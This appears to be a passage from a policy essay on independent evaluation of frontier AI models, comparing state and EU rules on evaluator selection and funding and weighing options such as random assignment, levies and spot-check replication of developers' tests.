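| Rules | Must the developer have an outside evaluation? | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer, subject to rules on independence and competence | Developer |
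| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Presumably the developer, with state standards for evaluators | Presumably the developer |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, if they can find a qualified evaluator | Developer | Presumably the developer |

None of these systems assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common pool. They regulate who may do the work and, in Illinois, what the evaluator may see, but they don't change the basic relationship between sponsor and evaluator.

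### What separation costs

Separating evaluators from the developer may reduce their access to the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, observe that most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Evaluators who could inspect a model's internal activity might find dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss, but their access would also give thieves and foreign governments another route to the model. A developer will more readily take that risk with an evaluator it knows and has chosen, as Anthropic did with METR. A law can compel a developer to open its files to an evaluator it didn't choose, but it can't make employees talk to that evaluator as freely as they would to a colleague.

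A shortage of experts also makes strict separation difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, so a strict rule against financial conflicts would exclude them. Brundage and colleagues would let people with such conflicts do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has none.

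The shortage would affect random assignment most. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. A lottery among AI evaluators might assign a specialist in coding agents to test a model's knowledge of virology. Drawing lots within each specialty would avoid that, but if a specialty had only two or three qualified groups, developers and evaluators would still soon know one another well.

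Any funder other than the developer will have interests too. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want accurate reports, but mainly about losses it covers. If its policy pays out at most $1 billion, it has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. If a levy on all developers paid for audits, no single developer could dismiss an auditor who found problems. But if an industry body ran the fund, it might still prefer lenient methods, because those would suit every member. The heart-drug panel had support from several competing companies, and competition between them didn't make it stricter.

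A public funder could also spread a sponsor's influence by accident, as the independent funder did in Holman and Bruner's simulations. A fund for AI safety evaluations that chose evaluators by the number of models they had tested would favour the ones developers had already picked, since developers decide who can test unreleased models.

Governments can compel access and handle classified information, which makes them hard to replace in testing for some biological and cyber risks. But a government may want its own companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may be a customer for the models it is testing. The FDA is a public body, and it still accepted a poor endpoint for the heart drugs. Tlaie and Farrell suggest a more limited role, in which national authorities certify evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to supervise auditors and a government to approve its standards.

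Having an independent body repeat some of the tests would cost less than having it run the whole evaluation. In Gujarat, the college staff who repeated the readings weren't eligible to audit those factories, so they couldn't win business from them. A government institute could repeat a random fifth of a developer's tests on the same version of the model, while the developer continued to hire the specialists it preferred. If a developer had misreported five results, the institute would have about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of them. To catch tests that the developer had run and hidden, the institute would have to draw its sample from the developer's logs or a register of planned tests, since the published report wouldn't list the hidden ones.
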